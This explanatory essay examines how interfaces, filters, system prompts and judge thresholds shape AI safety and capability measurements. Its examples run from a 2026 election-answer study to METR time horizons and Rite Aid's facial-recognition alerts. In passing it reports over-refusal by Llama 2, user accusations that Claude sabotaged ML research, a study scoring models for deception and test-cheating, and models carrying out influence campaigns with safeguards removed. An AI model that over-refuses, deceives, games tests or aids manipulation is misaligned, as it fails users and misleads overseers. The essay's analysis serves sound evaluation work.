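Researchers often test a chatbot's model through its developer interface, or API, because software can send thousands of requests that way. Most people use a website or an app, where the company adds instructions, filters and tools to the same model. The model and the product can therefore give different answers. In autumn 2026, this possibility led to a dispute over how often chatbots mislead voters.

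### What surrounds a model

| Layer | What it does | How it can change a test result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Can raise refusals of harmful requests, harmless ones or both |
| Input and output filters | Block messages that a classifier scores as harmful | Reduce harmful answers and increase over-refusal |
| Routing | Sends some requests to another model | The test partly measures the other model |
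| Web search | Finds current information | Prevents some outdated answers but can bring in errors from bad sources |
| Reasoning mode | Has the model work through a request before answering | May expose a disguised harmful request, or make a harmful answer more useful |
| Sampling settings | Control how much chance enters the answer | Change how often rare answers appear |
| Banners and links | Point the user to another source | No effect if the grader reads only the answer |

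On a website, the company usually chooses all of these settings. Developers who use the API can choose many of them, but not always all. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 models accept only their default temperature when reasoning is on.

### The dispute over voting answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were inaccurate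 or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

Gardner, who founded the nonprofit, does not say in the October announcement which answers came from which interface, but promises a full methodology with the final report. Readers therefore can't tell from the announcement whether the one-in-three figure describes what voters saw on Claude's website.

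Anthropic's objection could change Claude's place in the ranking, but it has much less effect on the overall result. If each service gave the same number of answers, leaving Claude out would lower the error rate from 13.9% to about 11%, so the objection can't account for most of the errors in the test.

Refusals also complicate the ranking, because a service that declines more questions has fewer chances to be wrong but leaves more voters without an answer. In the same study, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

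### Would the missing safeguards have helped?

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes what the company adds on its website, Claude.ai. The system prompt tells Claude to be politically neutral. When someone asks about registration, polling places or election dates, a banner directs them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. Claude can also search the web if that feature is on.

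An instruction to be neutral does little to correct a wrong deadline. The banner doesn't correct it either, but it gives the voter a chance to find the right one. A grader who reads only Claude's answer will mark it wrong whether or not the banner appears. So Anthropic could be right that the test left out a useful safeguard, and the nonprofit could also be right that the answers were just as bad on the website.

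Web search is the product layer most likely to change the answers themselves. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines and polling places differ between states, counties and precincts and change with every election. Without search, a model relies on its training data and will often give the last election's rules.

Anthropic gave its models more than 600 prompts about the midterms and measured how often they searched. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. The company concluded that the models consistently gave users up-to-date information, but it had counted searches rather than correct answers.

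These figures suggest that skipped searches don't explain most of the errors on the website. Suppose Claude searched for 92 of every 100 questions the nonprofit asked there and still got 33 wrong. Even if all eight answers without a search were wrong, the other 25 errors would have come after a search, so Claude must have found bad sources or misread good ones. This assumes that the nonprofit tested a similar model with search switched on.

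The researchers collected about 1.57 million citations from 151,872 answers, or roughly ten per answer, so many of the answers must have drawn on the web. But nearly all of the citations could have come from the six services other than Claude. A count of Claude's citations on each interface would show whether search was active in both tests.

Whether the nonprofit can call the results "comparable" also depends on how many answers it checked. If it checked 50 answers on the website and found 17 wrong, the true error rate could be from about 22% to 48%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 33% and 20%, it would need about 180 answers from each interface. The fairest test would be to send the same questions to both interfaces on the same day, without telling the graders which interface produced each answer.

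Anthropic is best placed to run that comparison because it knows which safeguards are active on Claude.ai. Until someone publishes one, the nonprofit's check on the website is some evidence that voters got similar answers there, and Anthropic's "may have been inactive" is only a possible explanation. The API results also matter because other companies build products on Claude through the API, and their users won't see Anthropic's banner unless those companies add one.

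### The same problem in 2024

A group of election officials, journalists and AI experts ran a similar test before the 2024 US election. They built a software portal to question five models (Mufarech, 2024, *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows*). One of their 26 questions was whether a voter could wear a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, where the law forbids campaign clothing at the polls. None of the models answered correctly, according to the AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024).

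The consumer products were changing at about the same time. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Google announced in December 2023 that it would limit which election questions its Bard chatbot and AI search feature would answer. In February 2024, after the test, Anthropic announced a trial of a pop-up that sent Claude's users to TurboVote. The company said it did not train the model often enough to provide current information about specific elections.

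A test through a separate portal could therefore record a wrong answer from Google's model to a question that Google's chatbot would decline to answer. The wrong answer would be evidence about the model, but the chatbot's users would have seen a refusal.

By September 2026, companies were letting their chatbots answer more election questions. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of the answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. A chatbot that declines every such question makes no factual errors but doesn't help voters, so letting it answer is likely to increase both the help it gives and the mistakes it makes.

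### Filter defaults at Google and Microsoft

Developers who use a model through an API may still get a filter they didn't ask for. Google and Microsoft have chosen nearly opposite defaults.

| | Google's Gemini API | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the filter grades | How probable it is that content is harmful | How severe the harmful content is |
| Default | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models | Blocks medium and high severity, allows low |
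| Can a developer change the cutoff? | Yes, for each request | Yes |
| Can a developer turn the filter off? | Yes | Only with Microsoft's approval |

Google's *Safety settings* explains that the adjustable filters are off by default because the models are safe enough without them for most uses. Developers can turn on filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content or attempts to get around the safeguards. The strictest of the three cutoffs for each filter blocks content with even a low probability of being harmful, and the loosest blocks only content with a high probability.

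According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, Gemini's built-in protections against severe harms, including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, stay active even when every adjustable filter is off. An outside researcher who tests Gemini on weapons with those filters off is therefore testing the model and these protections together, rather than the bare model.

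A 2024 version of *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* gives Microsoft's default cutoff. At that time, only "managed customers" could apply to turn the filters off, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. According to a May 2026 answer on Microsoft's support site, most customers still need special approval to disable the default filter. Most outside researchers therefore can't test the bare model on Azure, though they can loosen the filter.

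Defaults also change over time. In July 2024, Google's default in every category was to block content with a medium or high probability of harm. A researcher who wrote a test then without setting the filters, and reran the same code on a new model in 2026, would be comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one. The missing filter alone could explain an increase in harmful answers.

Even one company's interfaces can have different defaults. Google used to have a separate filter for election content, called civic integrity. According to Google's documentation in November 2025, this filter was set to its strictest level by default for most models in AI Studio, the website where developers try out Gemini, but not in the API. AI Studio could therefore have blocked a question about voting that the same model answered through the API. Google's current list of adjustable filters doesn't include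 civic integrity.

The names of the cutoffs can also mislead, since two developers can report the same setting and get different results. In the Gemini API, "block only high" considers only the probability that content is harmful, not its severity. In Google's example, "The robot slashed me up" may be less likely to count as harmful than "The robot punched me", although it describes something worse. On Google Cloud, the default method for the same setting also blocks content with a high severity score, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*.

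### Counting the requests a filter blocks

When a filter on the Gemini API blocks a request, the developer's software receives an error message instead of an answer. Testing software may treat this as a technical failure and drop the request from the results, which can badly distort both error rates.

Suppose a researcher sends a model 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. Without a filter, the model gives harmful answers to 40 of the harmful requests and refuses 10 of the harmless ones. A filter is then added, and it blocks 80 of the harmful requests, 28 of which the model would have answered harmfully. It also blocks 12 harmless requests that the model would have answered properly.

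| | Harmful answers | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare model | 40 of 200 (20%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| With the filter, counting blocks as refusals | 12 of 200 (6%) | 22 of 200 (11%) |
| With the filter, dropping blocked requests | 12 of 120 (10%) | 10 of 188 (5.3%) |

The middle row describes what users experience. Excluding the blocked requests makes the filter look less protective than it is and hides nearly all the over-refusal it causes.

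### What a system prompt can do

Meta's Llama 2 is the classic example of a model made too cautious by its system prompt. Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested it with *XSTest*, which includes 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it. It still refused nearly all of the harmful prompts without the system prompt, so on this test the system prompt mostly added over-refusal. Meta soon recommended leaving the system prompt out by default, so two accurate tests of Llama 2 with its recommended settings could disagree if one came before that change and the other after.

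This result doesn't tell us how much a system prompt changes a model released in 2026. Removing the prompt may have little effect on a newer model that already does most of what the prompt specifies, but a larger effect on one that follows the prompt more closely. Researchers have to repeat the comparison for each model and prompt, with both harmful and harmless requests.

Outsiders often can't reproduce a product's prompt exactly. Anthropic publishes the core system prompt for Claude's website and apps, and a researcher can paste it into the API. But when Willison, a software developer, asked Claude about an instruction missing from the published text, Claude replied that further blocks follow the core prompt. It said these blocks depend on the features in use and include the guidelines for web search and citations. A model's description of its own instructions may be wrong, but if this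 one is right, adding the published prompt to the API would still leave out the instructions most relevant to the voting dispute.

Willison also found a new paragraph in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 that forbids guidance on making or distributing illegal drugs. A test of drug requests through the API would omit this instruction unless the researcher added it. Whether the omission changes the refusal rate depends on how firmly Anthropic had already trained the model to refuse.

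### One model, two products

According to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable, the generally available version, has additional safety measures for abilities that people could use for good or harm. A harm rate measured on Mythos may therefore overstate Fable's risk, and one measured on Fable may understate what the model could do without those measures.

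Some safeguards replace the model instead of blocking the request. When Anthropic released the earlier Claude Fable 5, it sent queries on some topics, such as cybersecurity, to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on hacking could have measured Opus 5's responses instead, and if Opus 5 failed at a task, that would not have shown whether Fable 5 could do it.

Anthropic acknowledged that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers harmful and harmless sessions together, so it is not a false positive rate. If the safeguards act in 4% of sessions and one session in 1,000 is dangerous, at least 97.5% of the sessions they interrupt are harmless. A security researcher would trigger them far more often than someone asking for recipes, so the average is a poor estimate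 of how often either person would be interrupted.

Other limits are trained into the model, so switching off the outer layers won't remove them. In November 2026, some users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning research. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training, including work on kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on a chip. Comparing the website with the API would not reveal such a limit, because it would affect both equally.

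### When to switch the safeguards off

A test of dangerous abilities should run with as many safeguards off as possible. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack because a filter blocked the request, the test hasn't shown that the model lacks the ability. Someone might get past the filter, and the developer might later loosen it or release the same model in a product without it. Researchers also have to work around the model's own refusals, for example by testing a version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse. If the model is closed, usually only the developer can provide that version.

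To estimate how much harm a product does, or how often it turns away harmless users, researchers should test it through the interface the public uses, with its safeguards on and its default settings unchanged. This applies to the voting test, because its claim was about what AI services tell voters.

Anthropic ran both kinds of test on influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion, for example with fake personas. Before releasing Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, it checked whether its models could plan and carry out such a campaign on their own. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 each completed more than half of the tasks.

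Together, the two results show that low risk in use depends heavily on the safeguards continuing to work. A reader who saw only the first would think these models pose almost no risk of this kind, and one who saw only the second would think anyone with a Claude account could automate a propaganda campaign. However, Anthropic doesn't give exact rates, and it is unclear whether "without our safeguards" means without filters or also without the training that makes the models refuse, so we can't tell from the difference how much protection the filters alone provide.

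In a separate test, simulated users tried to draw Claude into influence operations over several turns of conversation. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time. Anthropic adds that monitoring and its system prompt reduce the risk further once the models are in use, which implies that the test included neither. The product running Opus 4.7 may well do better than 94%, but Anthropic would have to repeat the test with both in place to show by how much.

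Anthropic also tested both models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Opus responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet to 99.8%, which is one mistake in 600. A model that refused everything would have scored 50%, so this test does check for over-refusal. But it measured Claude's willingness to help, not its accuracy, so a chatbot could score 100% and still give voters the wrong deadline.

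## Where do judges and benchmarks draw the line between pass and fail?

Anthropic's figure of 94% appropriate responses depends on what counted as appropriate. Evaluators draw two lines after a model has answered. A judge first decides which answers are harmful, and the evaluators then compare the share of harmful answers with a pass mark or convert it into a grade.

### Partly helpful answers

A binary judge sorts answers into harmful and harmless. A flat refusal or a complete recipe for a poison is easy to classify, but a chatbot may also refuse and then name the ingredients, or agree to help and offer only useless generalities. A graded judge can put such answers in a middle category or give them a score, but to report a harm rate, someone still has to decide which categories or scores count as harmful.

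Suppose two models each receive 1,000 harmful requests:

| | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses | 890 | 950 |
| Helps partly | 100 | 20 |
| Helps fully | 10 | 30 |
| Harm rate if partial help counts | 11% | 5% |
| Harm rate if only full help counts | 1% | 3% |

Model C looks more than twice as harmful as D under the first rule, and D looks three times as harmful as C under the second. Partial help with a weapons request should probably count as harmful because it may supply the one step an attacker lacks, while reproducing two lines from a copyrighted song is much less worrying.

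*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) used a finer scale to test 11 open models for deception, cheating on tests and similar behaviour. In each of 1,052 scenarios, another model, DeepSeek-V3, checked the tested model against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The score was the weighted share of the criteria that the tested model met, and a score above 0.3 counted as a detection.

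The weights range only from 0.7, for a sign that could be innocent, to 1, for direct evidence such as a lie. Even on a short checklist of ten criteria with an average weight of 0.9, a model that lies once and meets no other criterion scores 1/9, or 0.11. The default cutoff therefore suits a search for models that misbehave in several ways at once, but it can miss a single serious act. The model with the fewest detections, glm-5, had a detection rate of 14.5% but met at least one criterion in 25.8% of scenarios.

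### How a judge's errors change the harm rate

Judges also make mistakes, and their effect follows from the formula in the first section:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. The next table compares two judges on the same 10,000 answers, of which 200 are harmful, a true rate of 2%.

| | Loose judge | Strict judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
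| True positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful answers flagged, of 200 | 180 | 140 |
| Harmless answers flagged, of 9,800 | 294 | about 20 |
| Observed harm rate | 4.7% | 1.6% |

The strict judge's reported rate is closer to the true rate, even though it misses three times as many harmful answers, because its misses and false alarms happen to partly cancel out. If the true rate were 20%, the loose judge would be closer, reporting 20.4% while the strict judge reported 14.2%.

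With the loose judge, the measured rate also can't fall much below 3%, even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. As models get safer, the judge's false alarms make up a larger share of that rate.

### Correcting for the judge

Anyone who knows a judge's two error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This correction gives (4.74 − 3) / (90 − 3), or 2%, for the loose judge, and also 2% for the strict judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting a confidence interval with the corrected rate. It also recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a calibration set, which is a sample of answers with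 trusted labels.

The correction is undefined if the judge flags harmful and harmless answers equally often, because the formula then divides by zero. A weak judge makes the corrected rate imprecise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a proof that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/J², where J is TPR − FPR. J is 0.87 for the loose judge and 0.3 for a judge that flags 50% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless ones, so the part of the margin of error that grows with 1/J is nearly three times as wide for the second judge.

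Small calibration sets cause more trouble when harm is rare. Suppose people check the loose judge on 200 harmless answers. On average it will flag six of them, but it could easily flag four or ten by chance.

| Harmless answers flagged, of 200 | Estimated false positive rate | Corrected harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 3% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 4% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 5% | −0.3% |

People would have to label about 4,500 harmless answers to estimate the false positive rate to within half a percentage point. That is a lot of labeling, so it may be better to have people recheck every answer the judge flags, though this won't find the harmful answers the judge missed.

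The judge's false positive rate may also differ on a new model. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of the harmless answers in the calibration set but only 1% of the new model's harmless answers, a true harm rate of 2% will produce an observed rate of 2.8%. The correction then gives −0.3%, and an evaluator who rounds negative rates up to zero will report that the model is harmless.

Despite these problems, raw judge scores are not a safer choice. Researchers routinely publish them with neither a correction nor a confidence interval, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

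Checks of model judges against human judgement are often small. In Nguyen and colleagues' repeated test of Llama 2, the model judge and an informal check by hand differed by about four requests, which could mean as few as four misjudged answers among 5,000. That check doesn't show how often the judge wrongly passes or wrongly fails an answer.

Kumarage and colleagues compared language models with people on a related task, rating the quality of the study's test scenarios. Three models gave the scenarios an average of 2.92 out of 3 for effectiveness, while two human experts gave a sample of 70 an average of 2.34. The models' ratings were higher on all five measures. However, the experts didn't check DeepSeek-V3's verdicts on the answers, so their ratings can't be used to correct the detection rates.

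### When rankings survive

A judge that makes errors can still rank models correctly. If its TPR and FPR are the same for every model, and its TPR is higher than its FPR, the observed rate rises with the true rate. The loose and strict judges would then rank any set of models in the same order, apart from chance, even though their observed rates would differ for every model.

The results of Kumarage and colleagues suggest that this often holds in practice for the cutoff on a graded score. They moved the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.5 and compared the order of the 11 models at each step. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, stayed above 0.95 for every pair of cutoffs. The rates themselves changed enormously:

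| Model | Cutoff 0.1 | Cutoff 0.3 | Cutoff 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| glm-5 | 48.2% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| glm-4.7 | 89.6% | 70.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.4% | 72.7% | 49.7% |

At every cutoff, glm-5 does better than its predecessor, glm-4.7, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.1, glm-4.7's rate is about twice as high as glm-5's, and at 0.5 it is 18 times as high.

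A correlation above 0.95 also allows some reordering. Among 11 models, five adjacent pairs could swap ranks and the correlation would still be 0.954. The paper's text says that Qwen3-235B had the highest rate throughout, but by its own figures glm-4.7 was higher at both 0.1 and 0.5.

A more serious inconsistency is that 5% of glm-5's scores are 0.71 or higher in the paper's main results, which is impossible if only 2.9% are above 0.5. The two sets of figures must come from different scores, or one is wrong, so the exact rates at 0.1 and 0.5 deserve little trust. There is better evidence that the ranking is stable. Ranking the models by how often they met at least one criterion, which uses only the main results, gives an order that correlates at 0.94 with the order at the default cutoff.

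The models in this test had detection rates ranging from 14% to 73%, so only a large disturbance would have reordered them. Models with similar rates are much easier to reorder. If one model has a true harm rate of 2% and another 3%, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of the first model's harmless answers and 1% of the second's, the observed rates are 4.7% and 3.7%. Rankings can also reverse when models differ in the kind of harm they do, as with models C and D.

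A developer can't tell from a ranking, even a perfectly stable one, whether a model is safe enough. With a pass mark of 10%, glm-5 fails at the default cutoff of 0.3 and passes at 0.5. Kumarage and colleagues chose 0.3 partly because it spread the models out most, which is a sensible reason when ranking models but not when deciding whether to release one. They acknowledge the choice is "inherently normative" and recommend looking at several cutoffs when the stakes are high.

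### How AILuminate turns rates into grades

The AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons publishes a safety benchmark for chatbots. The first version used Meta's Llama Guard as its judge, which *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) called "sufficiently accurate" for that purpose. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the benchmark's developers then identified problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on the next version, AILuminate.

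*AILuminate* (2025) bases four of its five grades on a system's rate of violating answers divided by the rate of a reference system. The top grade, Excellent, uses an absolute rate instead. The last column of the table shows what the grades would mean if the reference system had a rate of 2%.

| Grade | Ratio to the reference | Violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very Good | 0.5 or less | up to 1% |
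| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to just under 3 | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | 3 or more | 6% or more |

A relative grade is easy to understand, and it partly adjusts for the difficulty of the prompts, because harder prompts raise the violation rates of both the chatbot and the reference. But "Good" only means about as safe as the reference. If MLCommons replaced the reference with a system that had half the violation rate, a chatbot with a rate of 2% would fall from Good to Fair even if its answers stayed the same.

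Near a boundary, chance can decide the grade. If a chatbot's true rate is 2.9%, just inside Good, its measured rate on 10,000 prompts will reach 3% more than a quarter of the time, and it will get a Fair. AILuminate also grades each type of hazard separately. If 800 of the prompts concern one hazard and the true rate there is also 2.9%, the grade for that hazard is nearly as likely to be Fair as Good. An error in the reference system's rate is harder to notice, because it moves the boundaries for every chatbot.

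Judge errors bias these grades, because false alarms push every ratio towards 1. The next table shows the grades the loose and strict judges would produce without correction for their errors.

| True harm rate | Correct ratio and grade | Loose judge | Strict judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0, at least Very Good | 0.63, Good | 0.13, Very Good |
| 0.5% | 0.25, Very Good | 0.72, Good | 0.34, Very Good |
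| 4% | 2, Fair | 1.37, Good | 1.87, Fair |
| 8% | 4, Poor | 2.10, Fair | 3.62, Poor |

With the loose judge, even a perfect chatbot couldn't earn a Very Good, and a chatbot twice as harmful as the reference would get the same grade. The chatbots keep their ranking in this example, but most of their grades change. AILuminate's judge may be much better than the loose one, but the calculation shows why a benchmark with relative grades needs a judge with a very low false positive rate.

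### How reliable does a capable model have to be?

Tests of ability need a pass mark too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, and the headline figure usually uses a probability of 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have reached 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

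METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and records their times, then has a model attempt each task several times. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. If h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon at any other success rate p is

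h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80% this is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so two models with the same 50% horizon can have very different 80% horizons.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives figures that imply an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. The same curve would give about 16 minutes at 90% and 16 seconds at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the estimate.

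GPT-5, an older model, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures from METR's report cited by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, also found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter. If the ratio for the newest models is between five and the roughly eleven for Opus 4.6, their 27 hours at 50% would correspond to about two and a half to five and a half hours at 80%. The same model could therefore be described as able to do more than a day's work or only a morning's work, depending on the threshold.

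The required reliability can also change which model is ahead. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 led at 50% reliability with 1 hour 50 minutes, against 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 led with 20 minutes each.

A model's average success rate at its 50% horizon is 50%, but its success rate on individual tasks of that length can vary widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks are in the first group can rely on the model for them, so the average understates its usefulness on those tasks.

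### How certain are the horizons?

The 50% and 80% figures both depend on the curve. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which lowered the estimated success rate on short tasks and raised it on long ones.

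Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The two horizons still differ, but for Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon may be closer to four times the 80% horizon than eleven times.

The human times are another weak point. In January, METR (2026) announced an enlarged set of 228 tasks. It noted that 31 of them took eight hours or more and that it had measured human times for only five of those. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a safety policy had required extra protection for any model with a horizon above eight hours, this test could not have settled whether Opus 4.5 needed it.

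As with rankings, the trend in time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time.

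Equal multiples of a time horizon don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes fell within that 2-to-30-minute range and its 50% horizon did not, so a small gain in ability could have raised the 80% horizon by a much larger factor than the 50% horizon.

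The choice of tasks may matter even more than the required reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR-style tasks in September with OpenAI's figure for work inside the company. Naam puts the ratio at 133, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a separate capabilities index, and the estimate looks too high. A model's 80% horizon must be shorter than its 50% horizon, but this estimate almost equals the 27 hours that METR reported at 50% in November. Using 2.5 to 5.5 hours instead lowers the ratio to between 12 and 27. That gap is still large and supports Naam's main point that success on tidy, automatically graded tasks is a poor guide to performance on messy work.

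*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) used a different pass mark and also found that models did poorly. Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's "employee standard", not even the two that lead Epoch's own capability index. An employer can use a yes-or-no result like this to decide whether to hand over the work, but can't tell from it whether a model fell just short or failed badly.

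### Pass marks fixed in advance

Developers also set pass marks for dangerous abilities. Setting them before a test prevents developers from moving them after seeing the result. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. Naam describes this threshold as the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. The worry is that models could improve faster than people can check them.

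METR assessed the same kind of ability for the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. After testing the model and reading information from Anthropic, METR (2026) judged in September that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though METR was uncertain. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

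Both statements can be true, because a company can double its pace of research long before it can do without researchers. Readers might think the danger was still distant if they saw only METR's conclusion, or that it had arrived if they saw only the filing.

Fixing the threshold in advance didn't remove all discretion either. Anthropic's policy applies if the company observes the speed-up or expects it, and Anthropic based its announcement on what it expected from future models. If the policy counted only observed progress, Anthropic might not have met the threshold yet. Including expectations is more cautious, since safeguards take time to build, but it replaces a measurement with a forecast. A doubling is at least a definite threshold that outsiders could check if they had the data. METR examined internal data for a later report, but Naam complains that Anthropic made it redact the most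 compelling evidence.

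## Who should choose the operating point?

Anthropic wrote its own threshold for AI-accelerated research and decided when it had met that threshold. Similar arrangements are common. AWS chose Rekognition's default of 80%, a chief constable sets the threshold for British custody searches, and Google left Gemini's adjustable filters off. Each choice involves both a factual question about which error rates the system can reach and a value judgment about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

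NPL's test of the police search software shows how to separate the two. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the true positive identification rate from 99.0% to 97.4% and the false positive identification rate from 2.7% to 0.2%. If the right person is in the database for half of 1,000 searches, the higher threshold loses eight correct matches and prevents about 12 searches from returning a stranger, or roughly 1.6 for each match lost. If the right person is there for only 15% of the searches, it loses two or three correct matches and prevents about 21 wrong results, or nearly nine for each match lost.

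A laboratory can measure these error rates, and police can estimate from their records how often the right person is in the database, but neither has special authority on whether missing one suspect is worse than showing an operator nine strangers.

### Vendors and their customers

A vendor knows what its scores mean and has usually run the software on more faces or messages than any customer has. A customer who changes nothing gets the vendor's choice, so a careful default can prevent a lot of harm. But the vendor doesn't know what the customer will do with the results. For example, AWS gave police the same default threshold as people sorting pictures of chairs.

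Vendors also have a product to sell. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) report that their interviews with British officers revealed a worrying openness to "snake oil", with vendors repackaging basic tools and not disclosing how they work.

The organisation that uses the system knows how many wanted people to expect, how many alerts its staff can check and what a miss costs, which is the information the cost rule needs. But the rule gives a bad answer when the organisation leaves out the harm that false alarms do to other people. Suppose a missed shoplifter costs a shop $50 and a false alert costs it $1 of staff time. The shop's best cutoff is a probability of 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%. If a false alert also does $500 of harm to the wrongly accused customer, the cutoff that counts everyone's costs is 501 /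 (501 + 50), or about 91%.

### Rite Aid's threshold

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used cameras and facial recognition software to compare shoppers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of people, most of whom it suspected of theft or other wrongdoing. When a match scored above a threshold, the software sent an alert to employees' phones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed a complaint against the company in December 2023. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

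According to the FTC (2023), Rite Aid selected the threshold "in consultation with its vendors". The two parties with the most relevant knowledge therefore chose it together, but neither seems to have taken responsibility for the result. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid never tested the software's accuracy before using it and didn't ask either vendor for test results. The first vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifications in its contract.

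Rite Aid employees recorded thousands of false alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts. One photograph set off more than 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 stores. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme had listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance", which was a risk to the company.

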